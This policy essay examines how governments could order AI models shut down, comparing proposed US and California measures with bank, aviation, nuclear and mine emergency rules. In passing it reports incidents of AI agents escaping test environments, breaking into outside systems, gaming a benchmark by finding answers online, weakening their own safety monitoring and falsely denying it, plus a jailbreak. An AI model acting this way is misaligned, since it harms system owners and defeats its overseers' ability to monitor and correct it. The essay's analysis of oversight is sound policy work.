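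None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation. The executive order gives the agency until May 1, 2027 just to publish the application requirements for verification organizations, so a shutdown power could take effect before the state has certified anyone to test the switches.

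### Other proposals in Congress

The day after California's report came out, three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, says the bill would give officials a "targeted emergency authority" to use against models posing "a serious and immediate danger". It would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors promise due process for companies and are still asking experts to comment on the text.

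"Serious and immediate danger" is a standard, much like California's "imminent threat", but it requires the danger to be both serious and immediate. A grave danger that might arise in a year would not qualify, nor would a trivial fault happening now. This is somewhat tighter than a test of imminence alone, though officials would still have to judge both requirements with little information.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. According to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge a decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published the text and were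 still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

Blocking a release is less disruptive than halting a service, and it can work even when a developer plans to publish its model's weights. But a power limited to blocking releases would not help if officials discovered a danger after release, as happened with Fable 5.

The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House on the same day as the *AI Kill Switch Act*, is less forceful. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), its sponsors drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties as independent audits, incident reports, risk-management frameworks and ongoing assessments, with heavier requirements for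 larger developers. None of these would let officials stop a model, although audits and reports could provide the evidence for using a power to do so.

These bills also differ on state law. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act aims to replace differing state regulations with uniform national standards. The SAFE AI Act would set a minimum and let states go further. Whether California's shutdown power survives might therefore depend on which bill passes. If Congress overrode state laws without creating a federal power to halt models, officials could have less authority than under California's plan alone.

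### Older laws that officials could use

While Congress debates, Commerce can still use the export controls it used in June. The Export Control Reform Act lets it impose license requirements for reasons of national security or foreign policy. The Act also exempts most of Commerce's decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that an order violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but it can't make the usual argument that the agency's reasoning was arbitrary. Willful violations can lead to fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

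The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The law would therefore be easier to use against a Chinese model than an American one. In 2020 the Trump administration used it to try to stop Americans from downloading the video app TikTok, but a federal judge blocked the ban, partly because the law protects the exchange of "informational materials". An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answers are protected for the same reason.

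Emergencies under this law end after a year unless the president renews them. Presidents have kept renewing the Iran emergency that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979. The deadline does little to limit the power because the president can renew an emergency indefinitely without new evidence.

The Defense Production Act is a poorer fit, since Congress designed it mainly to make companies produce things. It allows the president to put defense contracts first and to allocate materials, services and facilities as "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth considered using it to obtain Claude, not to stop it. Officials could conceivably use the allocation power to move compute away from a dangerous model. But to control distribution in the civilian market, the president has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense,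 which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

### The texts side by side

The table leaves out the Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors have not settled most of these details. California's report is a set of recommendations, so some of its entries depend on a bill that nobody has introduced.

| | AI Act: risky systems | AI Act: general-purpose models | House bill | California report | US export controls |
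|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies, but most high-risk duties start later | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Recommendations | In force |
| Trigger | Suspected risk, then a finding that the system breaks the Act | "Necessary and appropriate", with a stricter test for reducing systemic risks | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Imminent threat, for a shutdown | National security or foreign policy grounds |
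| Decision-maker | National regulator | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state | Commerce Department |
| Permitted measures | Correct, restrict, withdraw or recall | Comply, reduce risks, restrict, withdraw or recall | Any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown | Immediate shutdown or corrective order | License requirement, which acts as a ban until Commerce grants a license |
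| Notice before the order takes effect | At least 10 working days to comment, unless urgent | Broadly the same right to comment | None | None for a shutdown, a chance to contest a corrective order | None for an "is informed" letter |
| Review | National courts, and the Commission if a member state objects | EU courts | Petition within 48 hours, D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Depends on the bill | Narrow, mainly constitutional claims and claims that Commerce exceeded the statute |
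| Expiry | None | None, but binding commitments can close the case | None | Depends on the bill | None |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $20 million a day | Depends on the bill | $1 million and 20 years in prison for willful violations |

Most of the exact numbers in these texts are deadlines and fines, and few of them limit what an official can order. The EU's comment period does bind the regulator, which must allow 10 working days except in urgent cases. Under the House bill, a company must petition for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, or it loses the right to each. The Secretary's only deadline in handling an order is five days to answer a petition, and missing it has the same effect as denying the petition.

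## What facts should trigger an order

A law can tie the power to stop an AI system to a number, such as a score on a safety test, or to an event, such as a death toll or an escape from a test environment. It can also require a breach of duty, such as a missing report, or only an official's judgment that a threat is imminent. The House bill relies on events, Article 79 of the AI Act relies on a breach, and the Commerce Department relied on its own judgment in June.

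| Trigger | Who can verify it | How quickly it goes out of date | How someone could game it | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, its cloud company and anyone who audits their records | Within a few years, as training gets more efficient | Train a small model on a large model's answers | Before |
| Test score | Anyone with access to the model and the test | Perhaps within a year | Train the model on the test, or pick an easy test | Before |
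| Event | The company, sometimes the victim or outside researchers | Slowly | Avoid looking for incidents, or call them bugs | After, though an escape may come before the worst of it |
| Breach of duty | The regulator, if it knows there was something to report | Slowly | File on time and reveal little | Either |
| Judgment | Only officials, unless they publish their evidence or a court demands it | Hardly at all | Officials stretch the words, and companies lobby them | Either |

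### Compute and test scores

Compute is fairly easy to check, because developers and cloud companies keep records of it. LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, told a California working group that compute thresholds are an "excellent initial filter" for deciding which models a law should cover. They are less suited to deciding when to stop a model, because compute measures how much work went into the model, and most large models never cause an emergency.

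A test score is closer to a measure of danger, but a model can cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing several models in July on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Some agents broke out onto the internet to look for the answers, and most of those agents found a correct answer without exploiting the flaw in question. An official who saw only the scores would have overestimated the models' ability at the assigned tasks and missed the far more worrying skill they had used to cheat.

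Scores also depend on which version of a model the tester uses. OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and a customer's version would have refused more. A law that set a maximum score would therefore have to specify the test and the safeguards, and someone would have to keep revising both.

Jailbreaks don't have an agreed score. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal grades a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first, because weaker models wrote the same exploit code. With a published scale like this, Anthropic and Commerce would at least have known what they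 were disagreeing about. But the scale would grade the drafting companies' own products, so a government would want its own testers to do the scoring.

### What happened when bank regulators used numbers

US bank regulators have used numeric triggers for more than thirty years. The triggers are based on a bank's capital, roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything and paid its debts. A bank with $100 million in assets and $95 million in debts has $5 million of capital, so its assets can lose 5% of their value before depositors and other creditors are at risk.

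In the 1980s, regulators let many savings and loan institutions stay open after their capital had run out, hoping they would recover. Many got worse, and the cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which sets out what regulators must do as a bank's capital falls. The system uses several capital ratios, and the table shows the simplest, capital as a share of total assets.

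| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | Nothing special |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | 3% to 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Between 2% and 3% | The regulator must also take a stronger step, such as making the bank sell shares or merge |
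| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | The regulator has 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship, or to justify another course |

A regulator that wants to leave one of the weakest banks open after 90 days needs the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and must document its reasons. That permission lasts another 90 days. After about a year, the regulator must close the bank, with narrow exceptions. The regulator therefore has to justify waiting, whereas under the House bill the Secretary never has to explain a decision to leave a model running.

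The financial crisis of 2008 tested these rules on hundreds of failing banks. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that every bank that entered the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, the losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never entered it. The auditors blamed the use of capital as the trigger, because capital usually falls well after bad loans and poor management appear, when it may be too late to save the bank. They found that measures of loan quality and ready cash also helped predict failure.

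That year, the inspectors general of the Treasury, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve similarly found that regulators had applied the rules properly and closed critically undercapitalized banks promptly, but that losses were still heavy. The economists Rebel Cole and Lawrence White estimated in 2017 that closing 433 failed banks sooner could have saved up to $18.5 billion of the $49.8 billion they cost the FDIC.

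Regulators could act before the ratios fell. The law lets them treat a bank as if it were in a lower category when they find it in an unsafe condition, and it gives them other enforcement powers. The auditors found that regulators had not used this discretion consistently, so giving officials discretion to act early doesn't ensure that they will.

Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized at the end of 2022. Rising interest rates had cut the market value of its bonds, but accounting rules let it report most of them at roughly what it had paid. Its unrecognized losses on those bonds were about $15 billion, nearly as much as the $16 billion of capital its parent company reported. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. None of the mandatory steps had ever applied to it. Its supervisors had issued 31 warnings that were still open,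 about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, but they had not made the bank fix the problems in time.

Capital measures a bank's ability to absorb losses, although it does so late. No existing measure tracks the danger of an AI model as closely. Delay is also a bigger problem with AI. Banks report their capital every quarter, while OpenAI's agents went from finding exposed Hugging Face passwords to controlling several of its computer clusters between July 10 and July 12.

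The bank rules still got the weakest banks closed, which discretion had failed to do in the 1980s. An AI law could similarly use a numerical threshold to force officials to act, or to explain why they haven't, once a model has failed a test badly. It would be a mistake to treat a good score as proof of safety, as seems to have happened with Silicon Valley Bank's "well capitalized" status.

### Events that nobody notices

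A count of deaths is harder to manipulate than a test score and doesn't go out of date. But events are hard to find out about, especially when nobody has died.

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on May 26, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. An internal team saw some of this activity at the time, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own models until July 20. A rule triggered by an escape can therefore allow an order much earlier than one triggered by a death toll, provided someone recognizes the escape.

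Governments may be no better at noticing incidents. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and opened non-public files. Australia's security agencies missed it. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) says that OpenAI told the government on September 10, in an email to a department's generic address. Officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until the company briefed them twelve days later.

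Outside researchers sometimes find incidents that companies have not disclosed. In September they found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki, and the company then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported later findings that pointed to agent activity before and after the period in the original report. Outsiders could find these posts because they were public, but they would find nothing from an agent inside a company's private network.

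When an incident triggers an order, officials depend mostly on companies to discover it. This penalizes careful companies, because those that watch their agents closely will discover more incidents than careless ones and give officials more grounds to shut them down.

### Reports that never arrive

A regulator can tell from its own files that a report is missing, but only if it knows there was something to report. The House bill's 15 days start when the company "becomes aware" of an incident. In OpenAI's case, that might have been when one team saw the agents online in May, or when its leaders understood the problem in July. The company holds nearly all the evidence of when it became aware. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would shorten the period to seven days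 but wouldn't make it any clearer when the period starts.

European law already has a duty like this. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving OpenAI's report about the German wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

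A duty to report is also unclear if the definition of an incident is unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act's definition of "serious incident" was written for finished AI systems and never adapted to models. An incident counts if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face intrusion. A company could therefore miss the deadline in good faith because it believed that such an incident didn't qualify.

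Even a definite breach is weak evidence of danger, because a careful company may file late and a report that a careless company files on time may reveal nothing. The House bill allows for this by forgiving minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. So a missing report is better grounds for an inspection than for a shutdown.

### Judgments about danger

A trigger such as "imminent threat" lets officials act before anyone gets hurt, and the wording will still fit future models. Outsiders can't verify the officials' judgment unless they see the evidence, and in June Commerce gave Anthropic its evidence only verbally.

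Such words leave officials free to be too lenient, as the bank regulators were when they had comparable freedom. Lenient officials also worried Davis. People usually worry instead that officials will stretch the words to reach a company they dislike.

### Five incidents of 2026 under the House bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, but its definitions are complete enough to test. The bill covers sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitor, and loss of control, but only when these occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The results below assume the bill had been law all year and the companies and their models were large enough for it to apply.

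| Incident | Does the bill cover it? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 jailbreak | No | The model did what its users asked |
| OpenAI models' intrusion into Hugging Face | Open | Whether a test ends when the model leaves the test environment |
| Medicare portal breach | Open | Whether breaking in was a goal or a means |
| Claude models' intrusions | Almost certainly not | The models were in a test and doing the task they had been given |
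| OpenAI agents that weakened monitoring | Yes | The bill names this behavior |

**The Fable 5 jailbreak.** Nobody died, and the model hid nothing. Nor was this a loss of control, which requires the model to pursue an unintended goal. The goal came from the researchers, though an official might argue that Anthropic never intended Fable 5 to write exploit code. The researchers were also looking for weaknesses, which is close to how the bill defines red-teaming. Congressman Ted Lieu presented the bill as an answer to this case and to future models with "insufficient guardrails", but it doesn't list weak guardrails as an incident.

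Lieu also named the Hugging Face intrusion, which is much harder to classify. The US House bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods. Hugging Face's servers were not a controlled environment, so an official could argue that the red-teaming ended when the agents reached them. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. Since red-teaming has to happen in a controlled environment, "other" testing may well include tests that don't. OpenAI could add that its evaluation was still running and that its agents were still trying to pass it.

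Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion also involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill is about technology that companies offer to others. That internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI's commercial models would make it a covered company, so an order might still reach the internal model, but the bill doesn't make that clear.

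Some of the agents' earlier misbehavior meets the criteria for an order better than the break-in does. During training runs in May, they used an internal software service to leave each other notes and then to reach the internet. The exclusion for testing may not apply, because training is not testing in the ordinary sense. The Secretary could perhaps have issued an order over the notes in May but not over the attack on another company in July.

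In the Medicare breach, an OpenAI agent was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent gained unauthorized access after the portal denied it information, and that nobody had asked it to. OpenAI said the agent saw only aggregate data and file names (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*), so the damage was far below $100 million.

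Only loss of control is left, and whether it applies depends on what counts as a "goal". If the agent's goal was to collect health statistics, somebody intended that and only the method was unauthorized, but nobody intended the break-in to the portal, if that counts as a separate goal. The bill gives the example of a system that behaves "contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a high-stakes context. This example doesn't settle the question, because the agent may never have had an instruction against breaking in. It is also unclear whether the agent was working for a customer or taking part in an exercise run by OpenAI.

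The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes three cases since April in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems because a vendor had mistakenly given them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) puts the number at four. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the environment was real. An official would have to argue both that the tests had stopped being tests and that the models were pursuing a goal nobody intended. The second would be very hard to argue, because the models were recklessly pursuing the task they had been given. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment.

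In October, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. The bill's examples of loss of control include altering safety restrictions without authorization and subverting a monitoring mechanism, and the agents were apparently doing ordinary work, not taking a test. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, so it could argue that the agents misunderstood their goal rather than adopting a new one. That would be a reason for a mild order, but the incident would probably still meet the bill's definition of loss of control.

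### What the definitions leave to the Secretary

The bill clearly covers only one of the five incidents, the weakened monitoring, in which no model broke into anyone else's system. To act on the three that involved break-ins, the Secretary would first have to win at least one argument about the bill's wording. Jailbreaks are even harder to cover, because no reading of the bill's list comfortably includes a person who persuades a model to do something dangerous. The Secretary couldn't close these gaps alone, because the bill lets the Secretary update only the definitions of companies and technology. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports, by contrast, that a federal agency would decide which incidents the law covers.

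The bill is also very broad where it does apply, because it sets no minimum size for concealment or loss of control. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents. METR believes most of them happened in real use. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR warns that such documents often give too little detail to judge an incident properly. Still, if even a few met the bill's definitions, the Secretary would have had grounds for an order against either company and could have chosen freely between them. Anthropic would have been the easier target because it had published more.

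Terms such as "goal" and "structured testing" seem factual but need interpretation, so the list leaves the Secretary a good deal of discretion even though it looks like a set of rules. The Secretary would interpret the terms first, and the company would have to dispute that interpretation while its model was offline.

Congress could instead base the trigger on whether a model had entered a computer system without the owner's permission. The Hugging Face, Medicare and Claude intrusions would all qualify, regardless of what the models were trying to achieve or whether they were in a test. The system's owner could help establish what happened, so officials would depend less on the developer. But this trigger, too, would need to exclude minor cases. Fortune reports that OpenAI's agents also used access keys that other people had left exposed online to download figures from an FBI crime-statistics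 site, and hardly anyone would shut down a model over that.

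## Acting before a hearing, and reviewing the order afterwards

A company that thinks an official has misread the trigger for a shutdown still has to switch its model off while it contests the order. The US Constitution forbids the government to take property "without due process of law", which usually means the owner gets a hearing first. But for more than a century the Supreme Court has let officials act first to protect the public, provided the owner gets a hearing later.

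### Rotten poultry and harmless vitamins

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold-storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry, which they considered rotten and wanted to destroy. The company refused. The city then stopped all business at the warehouse, which usually held about $2 million worth of goods. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued that frozen poultry would keep for three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing. The Court held that the city could destroy the food before a hearing. The owner could sue for damages afterwards, and the inspectors would have to convince a jury that the poultry had been unfit to eat.

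The justices were much more critical of the warehouse's closure, which seemed to them "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". They did not rule on it, because the company's lawyer had dropped the point. But an official who shuts down a whole hosted service because of one customer's AI agent, or keeps it shut to win a concession from the company, is doing roughly what Chicago did.

The decision, read literally, would also let officials delete a model's weights before any hearing, but weights are a poor comparison to rotten poultry. The poultry was worth little, and the city would have had to guard it. A company can lock weights away cheaply, and deleting them destroys a valuable asset and the evidence of whether the model was dangerous.

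In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court let officials seize goods before a hearing even without a danger to health. The government had seized shipments of Nutrilite, a dietary supplement, eleven times in about four months. It claimed that the accompanying booklet was misleading, but never that the product was harmful. The majority held that "where only property rights are concerned", a hearing at some stage is enough.

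Justice Robert Jackson dissented. The trial court had found that the government brought so many cases in order to harass the company and damage its business before any of them came to trial, and the majority didn't address that finding. *Ewing* would therefore give little help to a company that suspected a halt order was issued out of spite. The Nutrilite law did have one safeguard that the House bill lacks, which was that the agency couldn't seize anything unless the Attorney General agreed and filed each case in court.

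### How much procedure a company can expect

Courts still apply the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. George Eldridge, whose disability benefits were stopped without a prior hearing, lost the case partly because anyone who wins a later appeal gets all the missed payments. If the government mistakenly takes a company's model offline, the company gets no such repayment, which is a reason to give it more protection beforehand.

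People in Eldridge's position could also see a summary of the evidence and reply in writing before their payments stopped. By that reasoning, an official with even three hours to spare should show the company the evidence and hear its reply before issuing a halt order.

The closest precedent for such an order is probably *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn*, a 1981 U.S. Supreme Court decision. Congress had told federal officials to stop a surface mine immediately if it was breaking the law and endangering the public or the environment. Congress had in mind the 1972 collapse of a coal-waste dam at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, which killed 124 people. A lower court found the criteria too subjective, noting that three of the inspectors' orders against one company had later been overturned.

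The Supreme Court disagreed. The law defined danger as imminent if a rational person would not stay exposed to it for as long as the repair would take, and the justices considered that specific enough. They took the three reversals as evidence that the review procedure worked, although "a pattern of abuse" might have changed the result. An AI law that defined "imminent threat" with similar care would probably survive. But so few companies build the largest models that a pattern of abuse could take many years to appear.

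In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the government's power to seize property before a hearing. Federal officials had seized a man's house in Hawaii without warning, more than four years after police found drugs there. The Court held that he should have had a hearing first. It had once allowed officials to seize a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away, but a house can't be moved or hidden. To skip the hearing, the government would have to show that milder measures, such as a restraining order, would not work. The justices also thought a hearing especially important because the government stood to profit from the seizure.

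Weights resemble the yacht, since someone could copy them to another country within hours. But if the company may already have other copies, seizing one protects nobody. An order not to copy, move or delete the weights, with a hash recorded to verify them, would often be the milder measure the Court had in mind. Racks of chips are more like the house, because nobody can empty a data center overnight. If officials wanted the weights or chips for the government's own use, a court would have good reason to insist on a hearing first.

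### Emergency orders against pilots

Pilots, mechanics and airlines need certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020) normally requires the FAA to hear the holder before it suspends or revokes a certificate, and an appeal puts the order on hold. If the FAA declares that safety requires immediate action, it can act without a hearing, and the order stays in force during the appeal.

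The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, whether there really is an emergency. The board has five days to answer. If it finds no emergency, the holder can go back to work while the appeal continues.

According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, the holder has 10 days to appeal the FAA's order. The hearing must finish within 30 days, and both sides can question witnesses. The board doesn't have to accept the FAA's version of the facts, and it must decide the whole case within 60 days. The holder can then go to a federal appeals court.

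Congress added the five-day review in 2000, after the FAA had grounded Bob Hoover, a well-known aerobatic pilot. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reports that 24 people petitioned in its first six months and none succeeded. Six petitions failed on procedural grounds, and the board's chief judge denied the other 18. He had to assume that the FAA's allegations were true and could overrule it only for abusing its discretion. One pilot had lost his certificate about a year and a half after the flights in question. The judge held that an "emergency" could mean a serious situation, urgent or not. When the article's author asked him what could justify suspending an order, he replied that it would be hard to think of anything.

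In 2003 the NTSB dropped the abuse-of-discretion test, which had kept it from judging the urgency for itself, according to its *Practice and procedures*. It kept the assumption that the FAA's allegations are true. Critics called this fundamentally unfair in 2012, but the board answered that its short deadlines made the assumption necessary, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2012). Five days is too short to settle most disputes about who did what. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency* now lets the holder submit written evidence about whether there is an emergency, but there is still no hearing at this stage.

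Even this limited review could have mattered in June. Anthropic didn't dispute that the jailbreak of Fable 5 worked. It could have accepted everything Commerce alleged and still argued that the case was not urgent, because other public models could find the same flaws.

### How often the FAA turned out to be wrong

The published figures on reversals measure different things. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, covers 3,742 cases that the FAA began with emergency orders and closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997. More than three-quarters ended in a suspension or revocation, and the FAA dropped fewer than 5% because it found no violation or too little evidence. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) covers only air taxi and commuter operators, who received 52 emergency revocations between January 1987 and May 1991. Five of these, about 10%, were later overturned or reduced.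 In AIN's *Regulations and Government* (2007), a lawyer who had just won such a case in under five weeks says that only 1% succeed.

A low reversal rate could mean that the FAA is usually right, that reviewers defer to the agency, or that pilots run out of money before the appeal ends. The figures don't show which of these explanations apply.

Many of the FAA's emergency orders were not very urgent. In half of the cases in the 1998 report, the FAA took about four months or longer after learning of a violation to issue its order, and some orders took more than two years. Certificate holders could keep working in the meantime. In 1990 the FAA decided that people who were unqualified for a certificate should generally lose it at once instead of after the lengthy ordinary appeal. Emergency revocations rose from 184 that year to between 264 and 382 a year. The FAA's Southwest region used emergency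 orders for 38% of its actions against certificates, while its Southern region used them for 14%.

Officials who have a slow ordinary procedure and a fast emergency one, as they would under California's proposal, have an obvious reason to call things emergencies. Making the ordinary procedure faster might prevent more misuse than adding another qualifier to the word "threat".

### Reactors and mines

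The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order take effect immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if a violation was willful. The operator normally has 20 days to answer and ask for a hearing. It can also ask a hearing officer within the agency to lift the immediate effect on the grounds that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The agency's staff have five days to respond. The hearing officer can't suspend the order while considering the request, and even a ruling for the operator has no effect until the commissioners have reviewed it.

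In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The order had no end date, but the owner knew it had to produce a plan for running the plant safely and get the commission's approval before restarting, which took about two years. Such shutdowns are too rare to yield a meaningful reversal rate.

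Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must determine on the spot which part of the mine is dangerous and order everyone out of it except those needed for the repair. An imminent danger is a condition that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before it can be fixed. The order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger has gone. The operator has 30 days to challenge the order before a review commission that is independent of the inspectors.

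An AI law could copy both limits on the mine inspector by requiring officials to say which part of a service is dangerous and to let in the people who could repair it. In June, Commerce instead locked out Anthropic's foreign employees along with every other foreigner.

| Order | Trigger | First reviewer | Main deadlines | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order against a pilot or airline | Safety requires immediate action | Separate board | 48 hours to petition, 5 days to rule on the emergency, 60 days to decide the case | The board or a court can reverse it |
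| Immediately effective nuclear order | Public health, safety or interest, or a willful violation | Hearing officer within the agency | 20 days to answer, 5 days for staff to respond to a challenge | The operator meets the conditions |
| Mine withdrawal order | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Separate commission | 30 days to challenge | An inspector finds the danger gone |
| Surface-mine order | A violation, plus imminent danger to the public or environment | Secretary of the Interior | 5 days to answer a request for relief | Expires after 30 days unless there is a public hearing at or near the site |
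| House AI bill | One of four kinds of incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | 48 hours to petition, 5 days to answer, 60 days to go to court | Nothing specified |

### Who hears the first appeal

The US House of Representatives bill has the same 48-hour and five-day limits as aviation law. Aviation law sends the petition to a separate board, which must answer it, but the bill sends it back to the Secretary who issued the order, and the Secretary can deny it by not responding. The Secretary has already decided that an incident occurred and may have announced it publicly, so granting the petition would mean admitting a mistake within a week.

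Both laws also contain a 60-day limit. In aviation, the board must finish the case within that time, while the House bill limits only how long the company has to go to court. Under the U.S. Code, a pilot can choose between the D.C. Circuit and the appeals court for the area where the pilot lives, but an AI company would have to use the D.C. Circuit.

A more serious gap is that nobody outside the Secretary's department would question the witnesses, because appeals courts normally work from the agency's record. If the Secretary's experts had misread a log, the judges would see the experts' account and the company's objections, but they would not usually hear either side testify.

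The bill's first step is still probably constitutional, because the surface-mine operators in *Hodel* also had to ask the Secretary for quick relief and wait up to five days. But the surface-mining law then gave them a full hearing, which the Supreme Court relied on when it upheld the orders. The House bill offers no such hearing, so it is more open to challenge.

Finding an independent reviewer who understands AI would be difficult. The Atlantic Council suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess models, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau restrict a model only after the center issues a written finding. This would separate the testers from the enforcers, but both answer to the Secretary of Commerce. The center would be more independent as a reviewer of orders from Homeland Security.

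Reviewers of AI orders would have one advantage over aviation judges, who cannot have a flight from 17 months ago repeated: testers can often repeat a jailbreak in an afternoon. A reviewer with access to the model could therefore check some of the Secretary's claims within five days instead of assuming that they are true. Repeat testing would help less with an agent that broke into a system once, under conditions that nobody can recreate.

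### Counting the cost by the day

Suppose a shutdown costs $10 million a day and a dangerous system does $200 million of harm a day. By the break-even test, acting before a hearing is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the system is dangerous. At a 10% chance, leaving the system on during a five-day wait for a hearing would cause an average of $100 million in harm, while keeping it off would cost $50 million.

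Waiting longer doesn't change the 5% figure, because harm and cost both grow each day. But a mistake costs $50 million after five days and $600 million after sixty, so a fast review is worth a lot.

The official also has to repeat the calculation when new evidence arrives. Suppose the chance of danger was 20% on the first night. Testers then give the system a test that harmless systems pass 90% of the time and dangerous ones pass 10% of the time. Of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be dangerous, and 20 of those would pass. The other 800 would be harmless, and 720 of those would pass. So if the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous is 20 in 740, or 2.7%. That is below 5%, so the official should lift the order.

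If the model had started with a 40% chance of being dangerous, a pass would lower that only to 6.9%, and the model should stay off. A second pass would lower it to 0.8%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. A model that behaves well because it recognizes tests could pass both and still be dangerous.

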